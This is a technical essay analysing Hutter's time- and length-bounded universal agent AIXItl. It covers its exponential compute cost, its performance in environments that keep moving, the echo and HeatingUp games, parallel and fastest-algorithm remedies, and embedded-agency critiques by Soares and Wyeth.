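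Hutter sketches how AIXI would learn chess if its only feedback were the result of each game. It starts without knowing the rules, but quickly learns which moves are legal because illegal moves lose the game at once. It then learns which positions are lost and which lead to them, and gets better at delaying defeat. Lasting 20, 30 or 40 moves against a master is already quite an achievement. At some point it wins by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent will bring a reward, and from then on it plays perfectly.

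In this example, AIXI lacks games to learn from. If a game is too complex to learn in a realistic number of cycles, Hutter suggests rewarding individual moves. The teacher should approve roughly the better half of them, because a reward carries the most information when approval and disapproval are equally likely. Counting cycles and ignoring computing steps is a sensible way to describe this problem.

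Theorem 14 applies unchanged to untimed chess. If a one-megabyte chess program can justify its claims within the limits, AIXItl claims at least as much in every position. AIXItl's computing time includes a factor of 2^8,000,000, which has about 2.4 million digits.

Function minimisation is a broader class. Each cycle is one trial, in which the agent proposes an option and the environment returns a number. The agent tries to keep the numbers low. Hutter's examples include finding the cheapest way to build a car, a molecule that tastes of strawberries, and a painting that a certain person will like. Testing a painting requires showing it to the person, so the number of trials matters far more than the computation between them.

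A small example of Hutter's shows why such an agent should plan ahead. There are two options, each with a fixed number that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and lower is better. The agent tries one and gets a 2. The other averages 2.5, so an agent that cares only about the next result will always stay with the 2. Trying the other option raises the number by 0.5 on average in the current cycle. But with probability 1/4 it is a 1, which lowers the number by 1 in every later cycle, or by 0.25 per cycle on average. Trying it is therefore better if more than two cycles follow.

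Larger problems of this kind require much more computation, but the person does not like a painting any less because a computer took a long time to choose it. For such tasks, Theorem 14 compares AIXItl with every search strategy that fits its limits and can justify its claims. (Rewards must not be negative, so in the example one would use 4 minus the number.)

The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of towns, belongs to the same class, but the distances are known, so there is nothing to learn from trials. An ideal agent compares all the tours internally and gives the shortest one in its first cycle. Hutter, however, calls this "solution" unacceptable in terms of performance and says he has contributed nothing to the problem until he accounts for computing time.

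With l = 100 and t = 10^12, AIXItl uses about 10^42 steps per cycle. In that many steps, a simple program could measure every tour through 35 towns, of which there are about 1.5·10^38. With so much computation, it is no great achievement for AIXItl to match all the 100-bit programs that stop within 10^12 steps.

Hutter's RSA example is another task in which the environment waits. In a small version of the cipher, the primes are 3 and 11, and the public number is their product, 33. To encrypt the message 4, the sender raises it to the third power, which gives 64, and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. Someone who knows the primes can recover the 4 by raising 31 to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder. They can work out the exponent 7 from the primes, because (3 − 1)·(11 − 1) is 20, and 3·7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Anyone can factor 33, but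 real public numbers have hundreds of digits.

An environment that rewards correct decryption can be a short and fast program, since it only has to encrypt the agent's answer and compare the result with the ciphertext. Finding the answer is the slow part. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that predicting what actions will do can require extensive computation even when the environment has a short description.

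AIXItl could succeed at this task with a short program that tries every possible factor, which needs only a small l but an enormous t. It could also use a program with one of the factors written into it. That program decrypts quickly, so a modest t is enough, but l must be larger than the length of the factor. For a public number of 2,048 bits, a factor has about 1,024 bits, so the number of possible programs, about 2^l, exceeds 10^308. The crudest method of factoring would have to try roughly as many numbers.

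In a waiting environment, it does not matter which of these settings one chooses. Hutter remarks that no practical setup time is enough to find the factors, but in theory AIXItl could find them once and for all during a sufficiently long setup. The encrypted message does not change in the meantime, so the delay does no harm if the secret is still worth having.

### The price of not knowing which program to run

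When the environment waits for the agent, Theorem 14 can be read as an upper bound on the extra computation needed when one doesn't know which program to run. Someone who knows the best program within the limits can run it in at most t steps per cycle, while someone who knows only that a good program exists can run AIXItl, which takes about 2^l·t steps per cycle plus the setup. AIXItl's claim will be at least as high as the program's own, but its reward will match only if AIXItl also earns what it claims.

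The factor 2^l arises because it takes up to l bits to specify one program among the candidates, and each unknown bit doubles the computation time. Someone who knows the first 60 bits of a 100-bit program needs to run only the 2^40 candidates that begin with them, which reduces the factor from about 10^30 to about 10^12.

The computation time needed may be lower than the bound. Hutter mentions another of his constructions, which removes the factor 2^l but requires a one-time computation even longer than AIXItl's. He also suggests using genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers to find good candidates and their proofs faster than by checking every string. But he expects that eliminating the factor without giving up universality "will almost certainly be a very difficult task".

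*From Grind to Grasp* describes the same exchange in terms of knowledge. For a given task and required level of performance, it defines the length of the shortest additional input that lets an agent reach that level using at most B units of work. As B grows, the agent needs less additional input. For a task that some l-bit program performs well in t steps per cycle, Theorem 14 suggests two points on the curve relating input length to B. About t steps per cycle are enough when the agent is given the program's l bits as input. With no additional input, about 2^l·t steps per cycle are enough once the setup is complete, if AIXItl earns what it claims.

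## AIXItl in a world that keeps moving

Many tasks people want a general agent to do, such as driving a car, take place in a world that keeps changing while the agent thinks. Theorem 14 does not describe such a world directly, because Hutter's environments do nothing until the agent acts. But we can rewrite a moving world as one of Hutter's environments by building the agent's thinking time into it. Doing so makes clear which agents the theorem compares.

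### Turning ticks into cycles

Let W be a *moving environment*, meaning one that advances at fixed intervals whether or not the agent has acted. Each advance is a *tick*, in which W takes in one action and produces one percept. If the agent has submitted an action in time, W uses it for one tick only. Otherwise W uses a fixed *default action*, such as doing nothing.

The agent's *delay*, d, is the number of ticks between a percept and the agent's answer to it. An agent with a delay of 1 answers every percept in time for the next tick. An agent with a delay of 5 misses four ticks, during which W applies the default, and its action takes effect in the fifth.

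Such an agent might as well be taking turns with a different environment, W_d, which goes through the following steps in each cycle:

1. It receives the agent's action y.
2. It advances W by d − 1 ticks with the default action.
3. It advances W by one more tick with the action y.
4. It adds up the rewards from all d ticks and returns the total, together with the latest observation.

In reality, the d − 1 ticks pass before y arrives, whereas W_d works through them afterwards. The order makes no difference, since these ticks don't depend on y. If W is computable, so is W_d, because its program needs only the code of W, the number d and a few fixed instructions. W_d is therefore one of Hutter's environments, and Theorem 14 applies to it like any other. (The construction assumes a constant delay. An agent that sometimes finishes early can hold its answer back.)

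The default action is a modelling choice. In the model of Zimmermann and colleagues, the agent's last output stays in force while it computes the next one. *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, by Zimmermann and Cremers, describes a similar device for the environment. Clock signals inserted into the output of a slow process mark the passing of time, with 00 for a signal and 10 or 11 for an ordinary bit. This means that even a world that rarely produces anything new can have a percept for every tick.

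When the environment waits, two programs that choose the same actions earn the same reward, regardless of their speed. When the environment keeps moving, this still holds within each W_d, but a program's speed determines which W_d it faces. Zimmermann and colleagues use this difference to separate adaptability, which is finding better actions for the same situation, from self-improvement, which is finding the same action more quickly. Self-improvement in this sense can increase reward only if the environment keeps moving while the agent computes.

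Being faster is never a disadvantage in principle. An agent with a delay of 1 can imitate one with a delay of d by submitting the default action for d − 1 ticks and then the slower agent's action. So over the same stretch of time, the best possible reward in W₁ is at least as high as in W_d.

### The same rival inside and outside AIXItl

Let p be any program that Theorem 14 covers and whose t steps fit into one tick. When p acts alone, we call it the *free-standing* program. It has a delay of 1 and faces W₁.

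AIXItl needs about 2^l·t steps for each action, so its delay T is about 2^l ticks and it faces W_T. One of the candidates it runs is a copy of p. This *hosted* program finishes its calculation within a tick, but its action cannot reach the world until AIXItl has run the other candidates and compared their claims, so the hosted program also faces W_T.

Theorem 14 guarantees that AIXItl claims at least as much as the hosted program after the same history. In W_T, both receive the same percepts, with successive percepts T ticks apart. Whether AIXItl is better than p in practice, however, depends on how AIXItl in W_T compares with the free-standing program in W₁, which Theorem 14 does not address.

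The theorem holds for every history, including those the free-standing program goes through in W₁. If someone gave AIXItl one of these histories and waited for its answer, it would again claim at least as much as p. But in the moving world, AIXItl does not get to act on these histories. If l is 30, the free-standing program acts about a billion times for each of AIXItl's actions.

The abstract of Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* blurs this distinction. It calls AIXItl "effectively more intelligent than any other time *t* and length *l* bounded agent", and the word "other" suggests that AIXItl is within the same limits. Its program is short, so it may well be within *l*, but it takes about 2^*l* times as long as *t* allows.

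### The echo game

A simple game shows how large the difference can be. In every tick, the world shows a random bit, 0 or 1, and pays a reward of 1 if the agent repeats the bit before the next one appears. The default action is silence, which earns nothing. Suppose that

- l is 30 bits,
- t is 10^6 steps,
- the computer performs 10^9 steps per second,
- a tick lasts one millisecond.

The rival is a program that repeats the bit it has just seen. Even if it used all of its 10^6 steps, it would answer within a millisecond, so it would never miss a tick. A year has about 3.16·10^10 milliseconds, so the rival earns a reward of about 3·10^10 in a year.

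AIXItl needs 2^30·10^6 steps, or about 1.07·10^15, for each action. That takes 12.4 days, during which the world produces about a billion new bits. When AIXItl's answer arrives, it is correct only by chance, with probability 1/2. In a year, AIXItl acts 29 times and earns a total reward of about 15.

The rival earns about 2^31 times as much. It takes 2^30 times as many actions, and the remaining factor of 2 arises because AIXItl answers a bit that is no longer on display. In general, an agent with a delay of d ticks, where d is at least 2, earns an average of 1/(2d) per tick in this game.

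AIXItl does as well as possible in W_T, because the bits are random and no agent with the same delay could expect to earn more. Hutter's value is also measured over cycles, not time. Over 29 cycles the rival would earn 29 and AIXItl about 15, a seemingly modest difference, but those cycles would take the rival 29 milliseconds and AIXItl a year.

These figures leave out AIXItl's setup. With l_P at only 100 bits, checking all possible proofs takes about l_P²·2^(l_P) steps, or 1.3·10^34. At 10^9 steps per second, that is about 4·10^17 years, roughly thirty million times the age of the universe. The echo game continues throughout the search, and AIXItl earns nothing. To finish within a year, the search could cover only proofs of up to about 43 bits. A proof about a 30-bit program would then have 13 bits for everything besides the program's code. The search could be run before the game begins,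 but it would take just as long.

The echo game is consistent with Theorem 14, but it refutes the reading that AIXItl outperforms every agent within the limits t and l in whatever world they share. The rival could claim a value of 0 in every cycle, which is always valid, and AIXItl would satisfy the theorem by claiming at least 0, even while earning two billion times less reward. Hutter makes an exception for the time factor and the setup when he describes AIXItl. This exception doesn't affect reward when the environment waits for the agent, but it accounts for nearly all of the difference in the echo game.

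### When the delay costs little

The result depends on how fast the world changes and on what happens in the meantime. If the ticks were two weeks long, AIXItl could answer each percept before the next arrived, and its delay would be 1, the same as the rival's. W_T and W₁ would then be the same environment (again leaving out the setup), and the hosted and free-standing programs would do equally well. An agent that answers within each tick can therefore do as well in a moving world as in a waiting one.

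AIXItl's reward also depends on the default action. Suppose the echo game used Zimmermann and colleagues' rule, under which AIXItl's last answer stays in force until it gives a new one. Each answer would be correct in about half of the ticks, and AIXItl would earn about 1.6·10^10 in a year. This is half what the rival earns, but an agent that always answered 0 would earn just as much.

Now suppose that the displayed bit flips at random about once a year on average. AIXItl's answer is 12.4 days old when it arrives and nearly 25 days old when the next one replaces it. If AIXItl repeats the last bit it saw and its answer stays in force, it is right about 95% of the time and earns about 95% of the rival's reward. So the loss depends less on the delay itself than on how much of what the agent saw has changed by the time it acts.

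### Faster hardware

The most obvious remedy is a faster computer. On a machine 2^30 times as fast, AIXItl could run all of its candidates in a millisecond. It would answer every tick and could earn as much as the rival in the echo game.

But other agents could use the same machine to take about 10^15 steps per tick, while AIXItl's guarantee would still cover only programs that take up to 10^6. For example, a game could show a number at each tick and reward an agent for applying a fixed scrambling rule to it a trillion times and reporting the result. If each application takes up to a thousand steps and there is no shortcut, a short program on the new machine can finish in time. AIXItl would stop the same program after a million steps and record a claim of 0.

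To cover every rival that can keep up on the new machine, AIXItl would have to raise t to 10^15, and its delay would return to 12.4 days. The speed of the machine cancels out. If the computer performs s steps per second and a tick lasts τ seconds, a rival can use t = s·τ steps per tick. Running 2^l such rivals takes

2^l·s·τ / s = 2^l·τ seconds,

which is 2^l ticks for any s. For a given tick, reducing l shortens the delay, but it also removes programs from the comparison.

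A faster machine does help AIXItl if its rival cannot use it. A person, for example, cannot move their mind to better hardware. If a program within the limits could do a person's job at the person's pace, AIXItl could run that program at the same pace on a machine about 2^l times as fast. AIXItl still might not do the job as well, because it would also have to earn the reward it claims.

### One processor per candidate

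The candidates do not depend on one another within a cycle, so AIXItl could run them all at once. With 2^30 processors, each could run one candidate for t steps. The processors would then find the highest claim in 30 rounds of pairwise comparison, keeping the higher claim from each pair. If each comparison takes one step, a cycle would take roughly t + l steps instead of 2^l·t, or 1,000,030 steps in the example. A slightly faster clock would make up for the extra 30 steps and bring AIXItl's delay back to 1.

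This is the best of the remedies, at least when l is small. It removes nearly all the difference between a hosted program and a free-standing one, provided each rival has only one processor. The theorem still doesn't cover a rival that can use all one billion processors itself.

The processors also take up space, and no signal travels faster than light. If each one occupies a cubic centimetre, 2^30 of them fill a ball with a radius of about 6.4 metres. Light travels from the centre to the edge in 21 nanoseconds, or 21 steps, which is a negligible delay. At l = 100, the ball has a radius of about 67,000 kilometres, nearly that of Jupiter. Sending the percept from the centre to the outermost processors and receiving their claims takes at least 0.45 seconds, or about 450 ticks. At l = 200, the radius is about 77 light-years.

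The radius grows in proportion to 2^(l/3), so the signals take twice as long for every three bits added to l. Parallel computing reduces the exponent from l to l/3, but the growth is still exponential. The setup runs into the same problem sooner, because l_P is larger than l. Checking all the 100-bit proofs at once would require the Jupiter-sized machine.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic model would have to account for space, including the time needed to reach distant parts of a large memory. Katayama observes that the real world is vast and highly parallel and considers it unnatural to assume that the agent's computer is as parallel as its environment.

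### Hutter's fastest algorithm

In a footnote on removing the factor 2^l, Hutter refers to another of his results as an elegant solution, with the word "theoretical" in italics. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, constructs a procedure M that speeds up other programs. It starts from a program p\* that gives the right answers but may be slow. Let p be any program that provably gives the same answers, with a provable limit t_p(x) on its running time for the input x. Then M answers within

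5·t_p(x) + d_p·(time needed to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

steps, where d_p and c_p do not depend on x. M needs no advance knowledge of p or of the proofs. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that "well-defined" here refers to problems whose solutions one can prove correct and whose time limits are provable and quick to compute.

M runs three processes side by side:

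- Process A gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through all possible proofs and lists every program that provably gives the same answers as p\*, together with a provable time limit.
- Process B gets another 10%. It works out these time limits for the current input and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the best program found so far for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the program finishes.

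The factor of 5 comes from process C. Restarting with twice as many steps each time can multiply the total by 4, and C has only 80% of the computing time, which gives 4/0.8 = 5.

Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. The ordinary method takes about 2n³ steps for two n × n matrices, and Volker Strassen's takes about c·n^2.81, where c is a constant. When Hutter wrote, nobody knew whether any method needs only about d·n²·log n steps for some constant d. If one does, and its correctness and speed can be proved, M would take at most about five times as long as that method on large enough matrices, even without being given the method.

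One could take AIXItl as p\*. M would then choose the same actions as AIXItl, and Hutter sketches a version of M that handles continuing streams of inputs and outputs, as an agent must. In the long run, this version would take at most about 5 times as long as the fastest program that provably behaves like AIXItl. But nobody has shown that the fastest such program needs only about t steps per cycle. The echo program is fast, but it can replace AIXItl only if it acts like AIXItl after every history. If every program equivalent to AIXItl needs about 2^l·t steps per cycle, M needs about that many too.

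Even if a fast equivalent exists, M still has to find it, and the constant c_p accounts for the time this takes. Hutter gives c_p as about 40·2^(L+1)·L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 100 bits, this is 80 times as long as AIXItl's setup, or about 3·10^19 years on the computer in the echo game. A real proof would be much longer, because it has to include the code of AIXItl and of the program that replaces it. Process A can remember how far it has got, so M has to do the search only once. That delay is harmless if the environment waits, but a moving world keeps changing during the search, while process C runs AIXItl itself until process A finds something better.

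The other constant, d_p, is about 40·2^(ℓ(p)+ℓ(t_p)), where the exponent is the combined length of the program and the formula for its time limit. A factor of the form 2^l therefore remains, but it now multiplies the time needed to compute the limit. With a 30-bit program and a 10-bit formula, each step of that computation can add as many as 4.4·10^13 steps, or about 12 hours. If the agent calls M afresh for every percept, this delay can recur in every cycle. The version for streams spreads the computing time over the agent's whole life, but its bound limits the total time up to a given percept, not the wait for any single action, so an agent that is fast on average can still miss deadlines.

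In the echo game, even the factor of 5 loses 90% of the reward if the rival needs the whole tick, because an agent five times slower has a delay of 5 and earns 1/10 per tick. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that Hutter, then working with Schmidhuber, could reduce the factor to any number above 1. But if the rival uses its entire tick, an agent that is one percent slower also misses the deadline, so its delay is 2 and it earns a quarter of the rival's reward.

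Schmidhuber compares such constant factors to the gap between first and last place in an Olympic 100-metre final, which is small as a ratio but still matters to the runner who finishes last. He adds that constants above 2^500 make no sense in this universe, and that one may regard both Levin's and Hutter's search methods as academic exercises.

Hutter suggests that the paper could be read as a warning against O(…) notation, which omits constants however large they are. He notes that Strassen's method is slower than the ordinary one for all matrices that occur in practice, and asks whether searching for the asymptotically fastest programs tends to produce slow ones for inputs of practical size. His examples seem to support this, though he allows that it may be due to "our inability to do better".

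He does suggest ways to make the constants smaller, including better theorem provers, which he also suggests for AIXItl. More speculatively, he mentions that certain kinds of proof can be checked exponentially faster, which might reduce the constants to their logarithms. For a 100-bit proof, c_p is about 10^36, and the base-2 logarithm of that is only about 120. If this worked, the one-time computation would no longer be an obstacle, but it would still be an open question whether AIXItl has a fast equivalent.

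### Answering before the search is finished

A designer could let AIXItl answer in every tick with the best action found so far instead of waiting for every candidate, much as Katayama proposes for UCAI at a deadline. In the echo game, AIXItl has time to run one candidate per tick if the candidate uses all of its steps, so it would answer on time but would have evaluated only one program out of about a billion.

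The agent would do better if it acted in every tick while reviewing the candidates more slowly. Suppose the computer is twice as fast and can run two candidates per tick. The agent uses half of each tick to run its current favourite on the latest percept, and the other half to work through the remaining candidates. A full review takes about 2^30 ticks, or 12.4 days. If the agent chose the echo program after the first review, it would then earn a reward in every tick. In its first year, excluding the setup, it would collect about 97% of what the rival earns.

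Theorem 14 does not cover this agent. By the end of a review, the favourite's claim may rest on a history that is a billion percepts out of date, and another program might now claim more. The other candidates can't easily catch up either, because none can read a billion new percepts in a million steps. The agent does well in the echo game because the same program is the right one throughout.

### An agent within the same time limit

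The difficulty would disappear if some agent needed only t steps per cycle and was still at least as intelligent as every program with that time limit. It would have a delay of 1 whenever its rivals did, so they would all face the same W₁. Hutter writes that such an agent would be "the final goal" if AI is possible at all. He doubts that it exists, by analogy with probability measures, none of which is universal under a time limit.

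A measure is universal for a class if it gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other measure in the class gives it. This fails under a time limit because, for any predictor that stays within the limit, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor considers less likely. The predictor gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n). A second predictor can run the first and assign probability 1 to the opposite bit each time, so it gives the same sequence a probability of 1. The two probabilities differ by a factor of at least 2^n, which grows without bound, so no fixed fraction works. The second predictor needs only slightly more time than the first, and if the time limit allows for this addition, no predictor within it is universal.

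The same trick works against an agent, and Leike and Hutter used a similar argument to prove that AIXI is uncomputable. If a world runs a copy of the agent and rewards only actions that differ from the copy's, the agent earns nothing, while a rival that computes the agent's action and does something else is rewarded every time. This doesn't settle Hutter's question, because true value is an average over all computable worlds, and a world designed to defeat one agent may have very little weight in that average.

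Among the finitely many programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle, at least one has the highest true value before the first cycle. It could act alone, and it would meet the same time limit as the others. But nobody knows which program it is. Hutter's order also requires a program to be the best after every history, and this one may not be.

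## Whether AIXItl can learn its own delay as a fact about the world

A natural reply to the echo game is that true value averages over every computable environment, including worlds in which a lot happens between one action and the next. If AIXItl is slow, the effects appear in its percepts, and it can adapt to them as it would to any other regularity.

### What a slow agent can learn

The delayed world W_T is computable, so it belongs to the universal mixture. Its program must specify T, which is huge but can have a short formula. Suppose AIXItl holds back each answer until exactly 2^30 ticks have passed. The formula then needs only the exponent 30, which takes 5 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. Even if l is a million and T has about 300,000 digits, the exponent takes only 20 bits.

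Ten extra bits reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a thousand. This disadvantage doesn't last long, because a single contradictory percept rules out the no-delay hypothesis. In the echo game, this happens the first time AIXItl repeats a bit and gets no reward. On average that takes two answers, or about 25 days.

Knowing about the delay doesn't help in the echo game, because the bits are random. Suppose instead that the world shows a dial that advances one digit per tick from 0 to 9, then starts again at 0. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the digit showing when the answer takes effect, and silence earns nothing. The computer and the ticks are the same as before.

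By the time AIXItl's answer takes effect, the dial has moved 2^30 − 1, or 1,073,741,823, places. The last digit of that number is 3, so the right answer is always three places past the digit AIXItl saw. If it saw a 0, it should answer 3. The next percept shows a 4, and the right answer is 7. An agent that tries the ten possible differences in turn finds the right one by its tenth answer, within about four months, and is correct from then on, so at least 20 of its 29 answers in the first year earn a reward.

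A slow agent can learn which actions suit its delay, but learning doesn't make it act more often. A program that answers every tick still earns about 3·10^10 in a year.

The agent also doesn't have to learn that it is slow. An environment program without ticks could have just two rules: the digit rises by four in each cycle, and the answer three above the last digit earns a reward. This program produces the same percepts as W_T for every sequence of actions, so no observation could distinguish the two. The program without ticks is probably shorter, which would give it more weight.

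AIXItl benefits from such a hypothesis only if a candidate can use it to justify a claim, because AIXItl doesn't work with the mixture directly. Suppose the two-rule program is 40 bits long and 20 cycles remain. A candidate that always answers three above the last digit would earn 20 in that environment, which contributes 20·2^(−40) to its true value. If the candidate checks that the two rules fit the history so far, it can claim at least that amount. A candidate that answers with the digit it saw earns nothing there, so it cannot count this environment towards its claim.

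Hutter treats simultaneous moves as a one-step case of the same idea, in which the environment receives the action yₖ only after it has output xₖ. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the agent's move can affect percepts only from the next cycle on, so the agent learns the result of each round one cycle late. AIXI can play such games without modification because the mixture already contains environments whose current percept does not depend on the latest action. In W_d, the world makes d − 1 moves before the action takes effect.

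### Delays that vary

AIXItl's cycles will vary in length if it acts as soon as every candidate has finished or run out of time. But AIXItl is deterministic and starts with blank work tapes, so the history determines how many steps each cycle takes. Let D(h) be its delay after history h. One can then define an environment that advances W by D(h) − 1 ticks with the default action and by one more tick with AIXItl's action.

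This environment is also computable. Its program can contain a copy of AIXItl, run the copy on the history and count the steps. The copy adds little length because AIXItl's code is short. The environment program is very slow, but the mixture can still include it because the mixture has no speed limit. However, each candidate is limited to t steps, which is too few to run this environment. To use the hypothesis, a candidate would need a shortcut, such as a proof that the delay is always the same.

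Nate Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) gives an argument that seems to rule all this out. It considers a predictor whose hypotheses are the environment programs of limited length that run for at most t steps per turn. The predictor itself runs for more than t steps per turn, and so does any world that contains it, so it assigns zero probability to its own existence.

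Soares cites AIXItl as an example of such a predictor. The argument applies to the time-limited mixture that Hutter rejected. But AIXItl's limits don't apply to environments, so a world slow enough to contain AIXItl has positive weight.

### The same pace for every program

The delay D(h) is AIXItl's own, which causes a problem when AIXItl compares programs. A program acting alone would have a different delay, but the true value that AIXItl's candidates estimate is the reward the program would earn in environments that fit AIXItl's history of slow responses.

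Suppose a careful program needs 10 ticks per action and earns a reward of 3 for each, while a quick one needs 1 tick and earns 1. The default action earns nothing. The table compares what each program would earn in 1,000 ticks running alone with what it would earn at the pace of an AIXItl with a delay of 100 ticks.

| Program | Ticks per action | Reward per action | Total when free-standing | Total when hosted |
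|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 3 | 300 | 30 |
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |

AIXItl should copy the careful program, because a program gains nothing from being quick when AIXItl runs it. If each program acted alone, the quick one would earn more than the careful one, and either would earn at least ten times as much as AIXItl does by copying the careful one.

Further learning cannot correct this, because Hutter's environments receive only actions and have no access to the programs that chose them. An environment can delay the effect of AIXItl's answers by 2^30 ticks, but it cannot also make the same answers take effect sooner if another program gives them.

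AIXItl can learn that some actions shorten its delay. If it can order faster chips, the order becomes part of the history, and the delay D(h) can be smaller afterwards. But no action lets it choose to compute less. It runs every candidate program in every cycle before it chooses an action, so it has already done the full calculation before it could decide that a quick answer was enough.

### The HeatingUp game

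Soares published a game in 2014 in which this matters even though the players take turns. A robot, which can cooperate or exploit, plays against an opponent called Omega, which can cooperate or defect. Working out how to exploit takes the robot a lot of computation.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Robot exploits | 3 for the robot, 0 for Omega | 1 each |

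Omega can measure the robot's temperature, and it defects if and only if the robot heats up. A robot that knows this should cooperate without thinking hard, which earns it 2 per round.

AIXItl cannot get the 2, because it has to run all its candidates before it can output "cooperate", and running them heats up the robot. Omega then defects, and AIXItl earns 1 whatever it does. A simple program that always cooperates may be among the candidates, and AIXItl may copy it in every round. Over 100 rounds, AIXItl would earn 100 with the same answers that would earn the program 200 if it ran by itself.

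AIXItl predicts correctly here. It can learn that every action earns a reward of 1, which is true for AIXItl. Adding a heat sensor to its observations wouldn't help, because the reading would be high in every round, whichever action AIXItl chose. Omega could use a stopwatch instead of a thermometer and defect whenever the robot took more than a second to move. AIXItl would then lose half its reward purely because of its delay.

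The robot's loss depends on Omega's rule as well as on the heat. Suppose the robot ran hot in every round, so that its temperature didn't help Omega predict its move, and cooperated with probability p. An Omega that adapted to the robot would average 2p by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate whenever p is above one half. The robot would then average 3 − p, which is between 2 and 2.5. An AIXItl that played this way could therefore earn more than the cool robot against an adaptive Omega, but not against Soares's Omega, which openly follows a fixed rule.

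Soares's 2015 version has no opponent. An agent can easily take one prize from a box of ten, for a reward of 1, or break the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Breaking it open requires reversing a hash, a calculation designed to be very hard to undo. If the agent gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0. Soares writes that no combination of environment and agent in Hutter's model captures this game.

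This is too strong for a single agent. If AIXItl always overheats, an environment whose reward is always 0 gives it exactly the rewards it would receive from the box. But no single environment can match the box's rewards for every agent, because it would have to give a cool agent 1 for the same action that gets AIXItl 0. Soares is therefore right about comparisons between agents, and Theorem 14 is such a comparison.

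Cole Wyeth, who works with Hutter on AIXI, doesn't think the game is a good example. *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth's Alignment Forum post of 20 July 2025, distinguishes two cases. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn how they affect the world, including the heat they produce. If it has no such control, the problem is somewhat unfair, though the agent can still learn to predict that it will heat up.

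AIXItl is in the second position, since its algorithm fixes what it computes. The charge of unfairness is somewhat persuasive if the question is how well AIXItl learns, but weaker if the question is whether AIXItl matches every agent within the limits t and l, because the simple program that always cooperates is well within those limits and earns twice as much reward.

Wyeth proposes a harder case, in which overheating makes the hardware carry out actions the agent did not choose. Similarly, a robot might clean up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory. AIXI plans its future actions rather than predicting them, so it might keep returning to such a room, each time planning to behave properly. A delay is easier to handle because the agent's action arrives late but unchanged, and the agent can learn what late actions do.

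### Putting AIXItl inside a larger machine

Several readers of Soares's 2014 argument replied that the fault lay in how the robot used AIXItl. They were mostly discussing a companion game in which Omega trades cargo worth $100 for cargo worth $1, but only if the robot has first overwritten part of its own program with a simple commitment to the trade. AIXItl controls the robot's movements but not its code, so it cannot make the commitment.

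According to one reply, every robot that runs AIXItl needs a part that turns its output into physical actions, and the designer has to choose what this part can do. If the output could also change the robot's memory, AIXItl could make the commitment. The critic conceded that such a robot would probably destroy itself while experimenting, before it learned to win. Soares answered that the machine might still act intelligently, but that after rewriting its code it might no longer be AIXItl, and the proofs about AIXItl would not cover it.

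Another reader suggested a safer arrangement, in which AIXItl's action is a complete program written in a language in which every program finishes. The machine saves a copy of AIXItl, runs the program and then restores the copy. This preserves AIXItl while letting its program rewrite everything else in the machine. The reader admitted that AIXItl would still not understand that it could die, that it would have no control over the saved copy, and that any amount of time might pass in the world while it was thinking.

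This arrangement would also help in the HeatingUp game. Suppose AIXItl thinks during the first round and then outputs a program that cooperates for the next 999. If the robot cools down in time, AIXItl earns 1 + 999·2 = 1,999, which is 1 less than the simple program would earn by itself and nearly twice the 1,000 that AIXItl would earn by thinking in every round.

It even solves part of the problem of pace. The environment now runs the program it receives as an action, so the program's speed can affect the reward, and AIXItl can learn to prefer quick programs. In the echo game, AIXItl could think for 12.4 days and then start the echo program. If it chose the right program on the first attempt, it would earn about as much as the agent described earlier that acts every tick while it reviews its candidates. Each wrong choice would take another 12.4 days to correct.

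But the arrangement requires AIXItl to spend most of the time not thinking. The designer, not AIXItl, decides that the machine will alternate between long deliberation and fast action. Theorem 14 still applies to the choice of program, but it again compares AIXItl only with candidates that run at AIXItl's pace. A rival that runs on its own and can write the echo program in t steps starts earning 12.4 days earlier.

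Some readers also argued that AIXI could learn about changes to its own code the same way it learns anything else. The mixture contains worlds in which, from some moment on, the agent's output has no effect and a successor program acts in its place. In principle, AIXItl could therefore value an action that handed the robot over to a faster program. But it would need good evidence for such a hypothesis before the handover, because if the hypothesis turned out to be wrong, AIXItl could do nothing about it afterwards.

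### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI's hypotheses treat actions as inputs from outside the world, so an apparent fix is to have the agent predict its own actions too. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct version of this idea, an agent called joint AIXI. It assumes that a single random program generates the whole history, including both actions and percepts.

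This change can make learning harder. In the simplest environment they consider, each percept repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the percept will match the action, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts tends to zero as the sequence grows. By contrast, AIXI's own mixture includes the rule "repeat the action" with a fixed positive weight, so its probability for the same percepts never falls below a fixed positive number.

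Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to one, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions occur. They do not know whether this extends to random environments. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make the unscaled version fail, since they chose those actions adversarially in their proof.

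These theorems count exchanges between agent and environment, not running time, so the proofs would be the same whether each action took a second or a century. Joint AIXI might learn that it tends to repeat itself, but the history records which actions it took, not how long it took to choose them. If the percepts include a clock, both joint AIXI and ordinary AIXI can learn about their delay from it.

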